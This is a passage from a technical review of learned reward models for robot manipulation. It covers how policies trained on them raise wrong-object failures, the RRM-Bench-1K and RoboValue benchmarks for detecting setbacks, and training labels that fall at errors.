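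The robot's policy had first learned from demonstrations and sometimes opened the wrong drawer. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight frames, and its probability of success was the only reward. Robometer itself did not change during training. In comparison runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator also determined the outcomes, which are percentages of 512 test attempts per policy, averaged over three to five training runs for each reward.

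| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer's probability of success | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% |
| Robometer's progress score and stopping rule | 23% | 25% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31% | 16% |

All three learned rewards raised the success rate, but they raised wrong-object failures by at least as much. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was working. The simulator's reward raised only the success rate, which shows that the policy could learn the task without opening the wrong drawer more often.

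The policies behaved similarly on a real arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer and to 10% after training with the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 11% to 18% with Robometer and to 20% with the simulator's measurement.

### How a reward model can pass the usual test

Robometer seemed well suited to the drawer task. On the starting policy's attempts, it gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognise, because the robot had achieved little. Of 424 failures, 352 were of this kind, and only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Successes outscored the easy failures 91% of the time and the wrong-object failures only 54% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

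(72/424) × 0.54 + (352/424) × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Even a model that couldn't tell the two drawers apart would therefore score well on this test. The same problem affects any average over recorded attempts, including the prediction errors that correlated with policy performance in *RoboReward*.

Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction without changing the videos. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer gave every group of attempts an average score below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave attempts that had opened the middle drawer a higher average score than the others, 0.75 against 0.60. The model evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another.

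Robometer's training on wrong instructions explains how both results are possible. When two videos show different tasks, recognising the type of task is usually enough to choose the right one. Robometer's preference output was correct for 98% of such pairs in new scenes. To tell drawers apart, Robometer would need to be trained on pairs in which the robot performs the same action on different objects in the same scene, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

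This may also explain why Robometer reported no false successes in the bowl experiment. The bowl looks different from the other objects on the table, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer's stopping rule accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

During training, an outcome competes with everything else the policy does. Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty is

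π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β )

Here π₀(τ) is the starting policy's probability of producing attempt τ, r(τ) is the attempt's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy change more. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both successes and wrong-object failures were thus well above average. In a simplified calculation, suppose that every attempt gets exactly the average score for its outcome, which makes the score for the easy failures about 0.18. The ranking is then perfect, because every success outscores every failure. The formula gives these shares:

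| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures become more common until the average score of all attempts passes 0.61. After that, the slightly higher scores of successes begin to make these failures less common. A reward can therefore rank every recorded attempt correctly and still reinforce the wrong behaviour for much of training. To avoid this, the reward has to score wrong-object failures low, not just lower than successes.

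The argument also applies to partial credit, where the effect can be useful because grasping the block is a step towards putting it in the bowl. Pulling the upper drawer further out, however, doesn't help open the middle one. The formula leaves out this difference because it only redistributes probability among things the starting policy already does.

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by predicting the results of a second task before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the bright red cube more often only by stacking the decoy less often. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

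The researchers predicted more wrong stacks when the decoy was in the favoured position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the cubes were swapped. Wrong stacks then fell from 18% to 0%, and the correct cube ended up on the block in 88% of attempts. Both cases used the same reward model, so no one could have predicted both results from a single accuracy figure.

Prolonged training can also reduce success if failures receive the highest scores. In another drawer experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determined how the robot moved. In one run with Robometer's reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the simulator's reward, the same starting policy reached 54 successes.

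### Checking and repairing the reward

The explanation leads to a check that needs no training. Researchers run the starting policy, label the outcomes and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of a comparison group. That group is all attempts on the drawer task and the correct stacks on the stacking task. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the main training studies, and seven of those predictions came before training began. It needs only 120 to 512 attempts, but someone has to know which failures to look for. For instance, a check for wrong drawers would not reveal that the reward model's scores don't reflect damage to the cabinet.

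Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so the movement doesn't raise the score. On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and left the average for successes almost unchanged, at 0.61.

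Policies trained on the repaired reward did about as well as those trained on the simulator's measurement, with 31% successes and 16% wrong-object failures. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not help either, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, although the resulting policies also worked on the real arm, where they succeeded in 18% of attempts and failed by moving the wrong object in 11%. The repair removes credit only for moving the wrong object. If the robot pulls the correct drawer but doesn't open it far enough, the new frames still show that drawer as the robot left it, and Robometer has to judge whether the task is done.

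## Separating task state from elapsed time: RRM-Bench-1K

Robometer looked accurate on the drawer task because most of the failed attempts were easy to recognise. Moment-by-moment scores can also look accurate when recordings show a task advancing steadily. Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K in November 2026 with their survey of reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of 52 tasks and concentrates on real robot runs in which elapsed time and task state diverge. The researchers tested 27 evaluators on it. Nineteen are versions of specialised methods, including Robometer, RoboReward, Robo-Dopamine, TOPReward and GVL. Seven are general VLMs, and the last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

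### A reference score that can fall

The videos come from RoboChallenge, a service that lets researchers run their policies on real robots over the internet. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how a tester prepares each run by moving the objects until the live camera picture matches a stored one. The robots then act on their own, so failures, retries and recoveries arise naturally. The benchmark covers five types of robot with up to three cameras each. It counts every camera view as a separate video and also includes versions of runs with a narrower instruction. The paper's other figures imply fewer than 220 separate runs.

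RoboChallenge already gives each run up to 10 points. When the task is to open a drawer, a robot gets 2 points for reaching it, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling it open and 1 for returning to its starting position, minus half a point for every retry. A run that completes every step but needs four retries therefore earns 8 points, although the drawer is just as open as after a run that earned 10. This is a sensible way to grade a policy, but it doesn't measure the task state, so Liang and colleagues made their own labels.

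To build RRM-Bench-1K, researchers first divided each task into units, such as getting a particular object to a particular place, and wrote a rule for when each unit keeps or loses credit. An object that has to stay in place loses its credit if it moves away, whereas a required action such as pressing a button stays credited after the robot moves on. AI models then proposed time-stamped events, such as a completed unit or a failed attempt. Annotators checked these against the video and added events the models had missed. Finally, a program applied the rules to the events and computed a reference score for every moment. The program also gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails.

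In one run, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. The reference score rises during each of three failed attempts and falls back afterwards. After 19.6 seconds, with two units complete, the robot sweeps a shelved book and the shelf itself off the table, and the score drops to 0. For comparison, the researchers computed a score that keeps credit for completed actions, and it ends at 0.25. The two scores end at different values in over a third of the runs.

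### Four contrast suites

The benchmark groups its difficult cases into four suites, each of which separates what deserves credit from something that usually accompanies it.

The Action–Effect suite contains runs in which a robot makes a motion that doesn't have its intended effect. In one run, the robot makes a watering motion with a can but does not water the plant, and the can later tips over. The researchers plotted nine evaluators' scores for this run, and six of the evaluators, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their score after the failed watering.

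The Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite covers wrong objects, wrong destinations and steps in the wrong order. In its example, a robot sorting electronic products releases one into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress, and the scores of several specialised models dipped at the release and then rose again. Only the score from VLAC-Cut, which was trained on recordings that included failures and recoveries, ended near 0.

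The Persistence/Reversal suite covers achievements the robot later loses, like the books on the toppled shelf. When the shelf fell, five of nine plotted scores dropped to 0.05 or below. VLAC-Cut, which had handled the wrong-basket case well, ended with a higher score than before the fall. PRIMO-R1, a model trained to reason about progress in video, did too.

In the Visibility suite, one camera view misses the decisive moment. In one run, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and never shows the opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished run 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view, where it was expected to abstain or express more uncertainty but did not.

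No evaluator handled all four suites. The researchers selected cases that are rare in ordinary runs, so the benchmark can show which mistakes a model makes but not how often it would make them in everyday use.

### High VOC, few detected falls

The main test measures falling F1 over the one-second steps at which the reference score changed. VOC uses only successful runs, and Kendall's tau uses the final scores within each task. The table shows results from a single camera view. The general VLMs received the whole video in order.

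| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's tau | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock control | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
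| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

The clock control has the highest VOC and scores 0 on the other two measures. Robometer and RoboReward show a milder form of the same pattern. The 18 specialised evaluators with a single-view curve form 153 pairs, and in 52 of them the evaluator with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1. VOC tracks falling F1 more closely among the seven general VLMs (rank correlation 0.71) than among the specialised evaluators (0.38).

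VOC also varies widely between collections. TOPReward, using the same 8-billion-parameter model both times, scored 0.94 on its developers' own real-robot recordings but only 0.38 here.

A predictor that always answered "falling" would detect every fall with a precision of 9.8%, for a falling F1 of about 0.18. RoboReward, PRIMO-R1 and both versions of VLAC score below this. The researchers also report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. A predictor that always answered "rising" would get a Macro-F1 of 0.474, and nine of the 18 specialised evaluators do worse. Larger and smaller versions of the same model differed by less than 0.03 in Macro-F1.

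Some of the missed falls have technical causes. RoboReward's score stayed the same at 73% of the steps, as expected from a model with only five grades. Robometer received eight frames per video, and the researchers interpolated its scores for the seconds between them. In a typical video of about 15 one-second frames, these were about two seconds apart, and they were further apart in longer videos. A brief drop between two of them cannot appear in the curve. But sparse sampling doesn't explain why Robometer's score rose at 74% of the steps where the reference fell.

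Liang and colleagues also compared how strongly the scores correlated with elapsed time and with task state in the 131 runs that include a fall or end unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was stronger in most of these runs. This happened in 75% of the runs for Robometer, about 70% for RoboReward, PRIMO-R1 and Flora-Rewarder, and only 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so the scores generally followed elapsed time only slightly more closely than task state.

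*RynnValue* (2026) describes one way a model can produce a smooth curve that does not respond to setbacks. If it scores several frames together, it can continue the pattern of its own earlier scores. The RynnValue models prevent each prediction from drawing on earlier ones, and they train on shuffled frames with uneven gaps. On RRM-Bench-1K, the smaller version had a low VOC but the third-highest Kendall's tau among the specialised evaluators. Its falling F1 of 0.235 was only somewhat above the always-falling baseline, so these changes were not enough to make it detect setbacks reliably.

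### What counts as a fall

Most of the falls in the reference score are not lost achievements.

| What came before the fall | Steps | Share of all falls |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt ended in failure | 863 | 50.7% |
| The robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly | 704 | 41.4% |
| An achieved condition was lost | 66 | 3.9% |
| The robot put an object in the wrong place | 54 | 3.2% |
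| An action ended without its effect | 15 | 0.9% |

Many of these falls depend on the rule that gives temporary credit to an attempt in progress. If a robot reaches for a flower, misses and withdraws, the reference rises and then falls, even though no flower was ever in the vase. A scorer that gave credit only for completed units would correctly stay flat, but the benchmark would count this as a missed fall, because it treats an unchanged score as wrong whenever the reference changes. Even with no mistakes about which conditions hold, such a scorer would show at most the 66 falls in which an achieved condition was lost. Its falling F1 would then be about 0.07, no better than RoboReward's.

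The finding that no evaluator reliably detects falls therefore depends partly on whether the evaluators score unfinished attempts the way the benchmark does. The benchmark's rules are reasonable, since a useful progress score should probably give some credit for carrying an object towards its destination and withdraw that credit if the object drops. But different rules would change the results.

The scoring procedure also affects the results. Robometer's falling F1 was 0.50 on RoboPulse++, the similar test in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, and 0.21 on RRM-Bench-1K. Nearly half of the labelled intervals in RoboPulse++ also come from RoboChallenge, so a difference in robots is unlikely to explain the whole gap. RoboPulse++ averages each model's changes over five frames and leaves out the first and last two time steps of every interval, where the direction is most ambiguous. RRM-Bench-1K does neither,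 so a model that reacts to a drop one second late can miss it.

Lost achievements provide a cleaner test because a condition held and then stopped holding. The evaluators responded to these more clearly than to other falls. Robometer detected 55% of them, although its score fell at only about 15% of all steps. Its training on rewound video may have helped. The 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, while its score fell at about 33% of all steps. VLAC-Cut, which had the highest falling F1 of the specialised evaluators, detected only 15%, and RoboReward detected none. The 66 steps with lost achievements come from just seven runs, so one unusual run could change these percentages considerably.

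### Drops and wrong placements

The evaluators detected drops more readily than wrong placements. After a drop or failed release, the general VLMs detected the loss of progress 10 to 36 percentage points more often than their scores fell overall. After a placement at the wrong destination, that margin was at most 4 points for every VLM. When a VLM saw the whole video, it detected at most 6% of these losses.

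Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. In the basket example, the robot grasps, carries, lowers and releases the product just as it would in a success. Similarly, the spilled nuts in *Position* may have escaped notice because the robot completed the pouring motion.

Some specialised evaluators did better. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model detected wrong placements at rates 19 points above their overall detection rates, though none of the specialised evaluators caught more than half. The test is also slightly unfair to a model that recognises the mistake early. If its score stays low while the robot carries the product towards the wrong basket, there is no credit to take back when the product lands.

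A further test keeps the video the same and changes only the instruction. If a robot has put one of several objects away, the narrower task of putting that object away is complete while the full task is not, so the same moment should get a higher score under the narrower instruction. The general VLMs scored it higher in 68% to 90% of 322 such comparisons, the four Robo-Dopamine models in only 29% to 38%, and VLAC-Cut in 39%. A score that depended only on elapsed time or the appearance of the scene would produce ties, so the VLMs' scores must depend on the instruction to some degree. Their trouble with wrong placements suggests that they use the instruction more to determine how much work there is than to check where each object belongs. The Robo-Dopamine results are harder to interpret because those models ran with a blank picture instead of their usual goal image.

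### Failed runs that score like successes

The two suites with missing effects and broken constraints contain 34 failed runs. For each, the researchers checked whether the final score reached the median final score of completed runs of the same task. About half of the completed runs reach that median by definition, so if half of the failed runs also reach it, the evaluator is scoring failures much like successes.

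Flora-Rewarder, a trained model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, gave such a score to one failed run (3%). The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and the smallest Robo-Dopamine model, and 72% for the larger VLAC model. VLAC-Cut detected falls better than any other specialised evaluator but still scored failed runs about as high as completed ones. This is possible because a model can lower its score when something goes wrong and raise it again before the end.

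The best models' final scores usually identified the most complete run of a task. In the 28 tasks whose runs differed in completeness, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete run 85% of the time, and Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14 did so 75% of the time. A random choice would be right 44% of the time, and TOPReward was right 38% of the time.

Final scores also worked well for filtering runs. All the runs in Robometer's highest-scoring tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. Flora-Rewarder and the larger RynnValue model reached 90%, and RoboReward did about as well despite its very low falling F1. Filtering may be easier partly because it ranks runs of different tasks together. Robots complete easy tasks more often, so a model that scores easy tasks higher will fill the top tenth with completed runs even if it can't distinguish a good attempt from a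 bad one at the same task. RoboReward's modest Kendall's tau, which compares only runs of the same task, is consistent with this. The comparison within tasks is therefore more relevant to someone who needs the best of ten attempts at one task.

### Asking about pairs or sequences

The researchers queried each general VLM in two ways. In the pair version, the model received two pictures taken one second apart and had to judge whether the task had moved forwards or backwards. In the sequence version, it received one frame per second of video, in order, and gave each a percentage. The sequence prompt stated that a run could end in failure and that scores did not have to rise. The table shows how well five of the VLMs detected falls.

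| Model | Precision, pairs | Precision, sequence | Recall, pairs | Recall, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326 | 0.736 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.697 | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287 | 0.688 | 0.384 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.123 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.176 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.145 | 0.322 | 0.464 | 0.075 |

All seven VLMs detected more falls with pairs and raised fewer false alarms with sequences. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures correspond to roughly 600 correct detections and 1,250 false alarms with pairs, compared with about 415 and 150 with sequences. A person who wants to inspect every possible setback might prefer pairs, while a system that stops the robot at each alarm would probably work better with sequences.

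A model that sees only two pictures may mistake a harmless change, such as the arm moving away, for a setback. When the VLMs saw the whole video, they tended not to treat such changes as setbacks. Their scores stayed the same at 16% to 61% of the steps and fell at only 2% to 4%. The answer format also contributes, because the pair question has no option for "unchanged". The falling F1 figures exclude steps where the reference stayed flat, so they don't count any false alarms at those steps, which would matter if the answers served as rewards.

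RoboPulse++ shows the same trade-off with four other VLMs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, switching from pairs to sequences raised precision on falls from 0.50 to 0.81 and lowered recall from 0.29 to 0.07. Jev 1.14 was an exception on RRM-Bench-1K, where sequences improved both precision and recall. This may be because it computes its score from probabilities and so rarely gives two frames the same value.

More surprisingly, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected falls better with ordered frames than with GVL's shuffled ones (falling F1 of 0.305 against 0.240). Its Kendall's tau was also much higher (0.601 against 0.271). However, the two prompts differ in more than frame order. GVL fixes the first frame at 0%, and the sequence prompt's warnings may have reduced the bias towards rising scores. Running the sequence prompt on shuffled frames would show how much the order itself matters.

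### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Separate labels record whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task. Of the 1,117 videos, 715 show enough, 374 show part of what is needed and 28 show too little. The researchers compared 347 of the poorer views with a sufficient view of the same run, so the robot's behaviour and the reference score stayed the same. Macro-F1 was lower on the poorer view for 24 of 26 evaluators. The largest drops, about 0.13, were for GPT-6 Luna and the larger RynnValue model.

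Another 22 videos show nothing relevant to the task. Six of the seven VLMs still answered that the task was advancing at 55% to 99% of the steps when asked about pairs from these videos. This is partly because the prompt doesn't allow them to abstain, but it also suggests that these models tend to assume progress when the pictures contain no evidence. With sequences, the same models gave nearly constant scores, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible. The benchmark counts those scores as errors because the task was advancing out of view.

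No evaluator in the study could report that it had too little evidence. ProgressLM's "n/a" answer is the closest existing option, but according to the paper, it flags a mismatch with the demonstration, not a missing view.

Extra cameras helped some models but not all. On 205 sets of synchronised videos, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falling with pairs rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received three views instead of one, so some missed falls come from seeing too little of the scene. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into a single picture, did not improve. Robo-Dopamine's Macro-F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10, but this model normally takes input from several cameras, and in the single-view test the same picture filled all three of its camera slots. Its answers also changed when the researchers made a different camera in the same set the main one.

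### Robots and rewards outside the benchmark

All the runs come from one platform, RoboChallenge, whose original 30 tasks are all done by robot arms on or around a table. The number of videos also overstates the benchmark's size, because several videos can show the same failure from different views. When the researchers used only one view per run, the models' ranking by VOC hardly changed. Their ranking by Kendall's tau changed somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings.

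The study also leaves out plain CLIP similarity rewards, so it doesn't test whether they track the task state better or worse than newer models. A scorer that sees one frame at a time has no direct access to elapsed time, and its score might well drop when a shelf falls over. But it might also drop whenever the arm covers an object, which would produce many false alarms. The researchers have released RRM-Hub, a toolbox that runs the same tests on new models, so it would be fairly simple to add a CLIP reward and find out.

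## Failures and recoveries within one attempt: RoboValue and models trained on setbacks

The lost achievements in RRM-Bench-1K come from only seven runs, too few to show how a score behaves when a robot makes a mistake and then repairs it. *RoboValue* staged many more runs of this kind. Operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer two-armed robots through 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. The 2,792 test runs include clean successes, mistakes, and different valid ways of doing the same task.

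### One mistake, three continuations

Each failure scenario starts with a mistake and has three versions, in which the robot carries on without correcting the mistake, repairs it, or tries to repair it and fails. For example, after dropping the block on the way to the bowl, the robot might move on to the next object, pick the block up again, or reach for it and miss. An operator performs each version separately, so the three runs are similar but not identical up to the mistake.

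Annotators mark the beginning and end of the mistake and the moment when the result of a repair becomes visible. For each stage, the benchmark computes the trend of the score:

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ|vⱼ − vᵢ|

The sums cover all pairs of moments with i before j, v is the score, and w is the length of time each moment represents. D is positive if the score mostly rises and negative if it mostly falls.

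The score must fall during the mistake. If the robot then continues without attempting a repair, the score must not rise. If the robot attempts a repair, the score must rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the repair works or fall if it doesn't. A run passes only if every trend is right. A score with random trends would pass 25% of the runs without a repair attempt, 12.5% of those with a successful repair, and 12.5% of those with a failed repair, or 17% on average.

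Three further tests use successful runs. The first plays a run forwards and then backwards as one video and averages the correlation with the true direction of progress over the two halves, so a clock gets 0. The second compares the rise in score under the true instruction with the rise under four altered ones, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. The run passes if the true instruction gives the largest rise, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The third checks whether a subtask earns the same credit early and late in a run:

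consistency = (G − S) / (G + S)

G is the typical size of the subtask gains, and S is how much the gain for the same subtask typically varies between valid orders. The result is 1 if each subtask's gain is the same in every valid order, and 0 if the variation is as large as the gains.

| Model | VOC | Forwards and backwards | Recovery runs passed | Instruction test passed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
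| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 33% | 47% | 0.67 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 27% | 70% | 0.51 |
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.25 | 16% | 26% | 0.38 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.94 | 39% | 1% | 0.39 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 25% | 29% | 0.32 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 3% | 13% | – |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 34% | 4% | 0.00 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 24% | 6% | −0.08 |

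Robo-Dopamine could refer to one demonstration of each task. The other 17 models in the table had no demonstration, and their median pass rate on the recovery runs was 23%, not far above chance.

### Good on steady progress, poor on mistakes

GPT-6.1 Sol tracked successful runs almost perfectly, whether they were played forwards or backwards, but passed only a third of the recovery runs. The gap is clearer with Robometer, whose score usually fell when a successful run was played backwards but fell during only about half of the staged mistakes. Robometer was trained on rewound video, so it may have learned to recognise a robot retracing its path, which is not what most mistakes look like.

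The evaluators' scores also did not reliably show whether a repair had worked. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89% of the successful repairs but fell after only 48% of the failed ones. For Flora, the grading model that also did well on RRM-Bench-1K, the figures were 89% and 42%. In one failed repair, Robo-Dopamine 2.0's score dropped briefly and then recovered, even though the error was still there.

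RRM-Bench-1K left out similarity rewards, but LIV provides some evidence on them. Although LIV's 24% on the recovery runs looks competitive, its score tended to fall whether or not the repair had worked, rising after only 37% of successful repairs and falling after 67% of failed ones. Its score did not track progress through successful runs either, with a VOC of 0.08.

As in RRM-Bench-1K, the test's rules penalize coarse scores such as RoboReward's and any scorer that credits only completed conditions. But the rules don't account for scores that rise after an uncorrected mistake, as GPT-6.1 Sol's and Flora's did in more than half of those runs.

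Final scores were much more reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora both scored a successful run above an unsuccessful run of the same task 90% of the time, and Robometer did so 81% of the time. The strongest models thus usually detected by the end that something was missing, as an end-state detector would. They were much worse at detecting when the mistake began. On average, the largest drop in Flora's score came a quarter of the run's length before or after the start of the mistake. Always guessing the middle of the run would be just as accurate if mistakes were spread evenly over the runs.

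An evaluator can also produce a good progress curve without knowing which step the robot is on. One test had a language model compare each evaluator's description of the current subtask with the possible subtasks and assign a probability to the correct one. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 0.54 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.30 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Credit for a subtask also depended on when the robot did it. In a tea-set task whose subtasks can be done in several valid orders, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first. Its consistency on this task was −0.41, meaning the gains for the same subtask varied by more than twice their typical size. A robot that learned from these gains would value the same action differently depending on its place in the sequence.

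### Labels that fall at errors

These weaknesses could come from training on t/T labels, which keep rising even while the robot is dropping something. Several groups tried to correct this in 2026 with labels that fall when the robot makes an error.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* gives a simple rule for such labels. Annotators divide a run into stages and mark the errors. The label normally rises in a straight line from the beginning of a stage to its end. During an error of length L it falls at the rate

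β = min(α, v / L)

where v is the label just before the error and α is the rate at which it had been rising. The label then rises again, just fast enough to reach the stage's normal end value on time.

Suppose a robot grasps the block at second 4 and drops it at second 6. The annotated error lasts until second 8. The robot grasps the block again at second 12, reaches the bowl at second 16 and finishes at second 20. If the three stages (grasping, carrying and placing) each count for a third, the labels are as follows. The last column uses the progress scale from the earlier block-and-bowl example.

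| Second | t/T label | Label that falls at errors | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new label falls at the right time, but not far enough. At second 8 the block is back on the table, yet the label still has the value for holding it. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much progress the robot loses, so dropping the block quickly lowers the label only slightly.

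The paper applies this rule to ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 real runs in which one type of robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Only 263 of the runs contain mistakes, and all of them end in success. The researchers trained a recurrent model, REMORA, which updates a memory of earlier frames as new ones arrive. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels and, among the likely levels, chooses the one closest to its previous estimate.

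For comparison, they trained SARM, an earlier progress model, on the same labels. REMORA's average error was lower than SARM's on both parcels (0.011 against 0.018) and bottles (0.033 against 0.035), and its curves were much smoother. But SARM ordered the bottle frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against REMORA's 0.96.

These results don't show whether falling labels help, because both models used them. The averages are also a weak test of how the models handle mistakes, because only one of the 196 parcel test runs contains a mistake, and frames with mistakes make up about 3% of the annotated bottle frames. A model could miss many of the falls and still have a low average error.

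### Comparisons instead of percentages

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the labels more directly. Its method, retry-supervised value learning (ReTVL), requires one mark for each mistake, placed when the robot begins to correct it. The model learns to score frames close to this moment lower than frames a little earlier or later. Frames elsewhere in a successful run keep their t/T labels.

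The researchers trained on 30 runs of each of four real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, and tested on 20 other runs of each. The table shows how often the score was higher before and after a retry than at the retry. The last three models started from Robometer and used the same training settings.

| Training | VOC | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
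| Robometer without further training | 0.99 | 9% | 83% |
| Labels based on time to success | 0.99 | 30% | 85% |
| Progress labels with drops written in | 0.99 | 49% | 74% |
| Comparisons around retries (ReTVL) | 0.99 | 74% | 97% |

All four had nearly the same VOC but responded very differently to mistakes, which supports the view that the labels are part of the problem. Writing drops into the labels helped the model detect the decline before a retry, but comparisons helped much more, perhaps because they don't require anyone to guess how large each drop should be.

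The test favours ReTVL because it checks for the same dip that ReTVL was trained to produce. A model could also learn to recognise the movements of a robot starting again without detecting what had gone wrong. But the scores were useful for imitation learning. When Qin and colleagues used them to weight demonstrations that contained mistakes, the average success rate was 80%, compared with 63% with weights from the time-based model and 41% without weights.

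*Event2Reward* applies the same idea to failed attempts as well as successful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked stalls, losses of progress and recoveries in recordings drawn from about 100,000 real robot runs. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the frames with the cup on the table must score below both the frame before the drop and the frame after the recovery. The penalty for such a frame is

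ℓ = max( 0, pₜ − min(p_before, p_after) + m )²

where p is the predicted progress and m is the required margin. With 0.5 before the drop, 0.5 after the recovery and a margin of 0.1, any score above 0.4 incurs a penalty. Successful runs without such events still supply t/T labels, which fix the scale.

The fixed scale was necessary. A model that continued training on comparisons alone ordered the most frames correctly, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a run, too little to be useful as a reward. The researchers then trained policies on four simulated LIBERO tasks, rewarding changes in predicted progress along with task success. Averaged over training, the success rate was 37% with both kinds of label, 20% with t/T labels alone, and 19% when the researchers replaced the comparisons within runs with preferences between whole attempts, which don't show when the worse attempt went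 wrong.

The reward model still made many mistakes. On 46 held-out runs in which the robot permanently lost progress, it satisfied 54% of the required comparisons, up from 42% with t/T labels alone. This modest improvement was evidently enough to speed up learning.

### Simulated failures and a different kind of model

Simulation can supply failures in large numbers. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated about 12,500 simulated runs for *DenseReward*, roughly 10,200 of them by interfering with the robot. They switched off collision avoidance, moved the grasp target so that the fingers closed on air, or twisted the arm while it carried an object. In failed runs, the labels rise until the failure and then decline. When the robot recovers from a collision, they drop and then climb again, but only 255 runs include such a recovery.

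After training on these and other runs, the model had an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the next best model, RoboReward 8B. Without failures in its training data, its error was 0.131, so about two thirds of its lead came from something other than the failures, probably in part from learning how these particular labels work. On real recordings from DROID, its error was 0.259, which was lower than its rivals' errors but no lower than always answering 0.5 would give if the labels were evenly spread.

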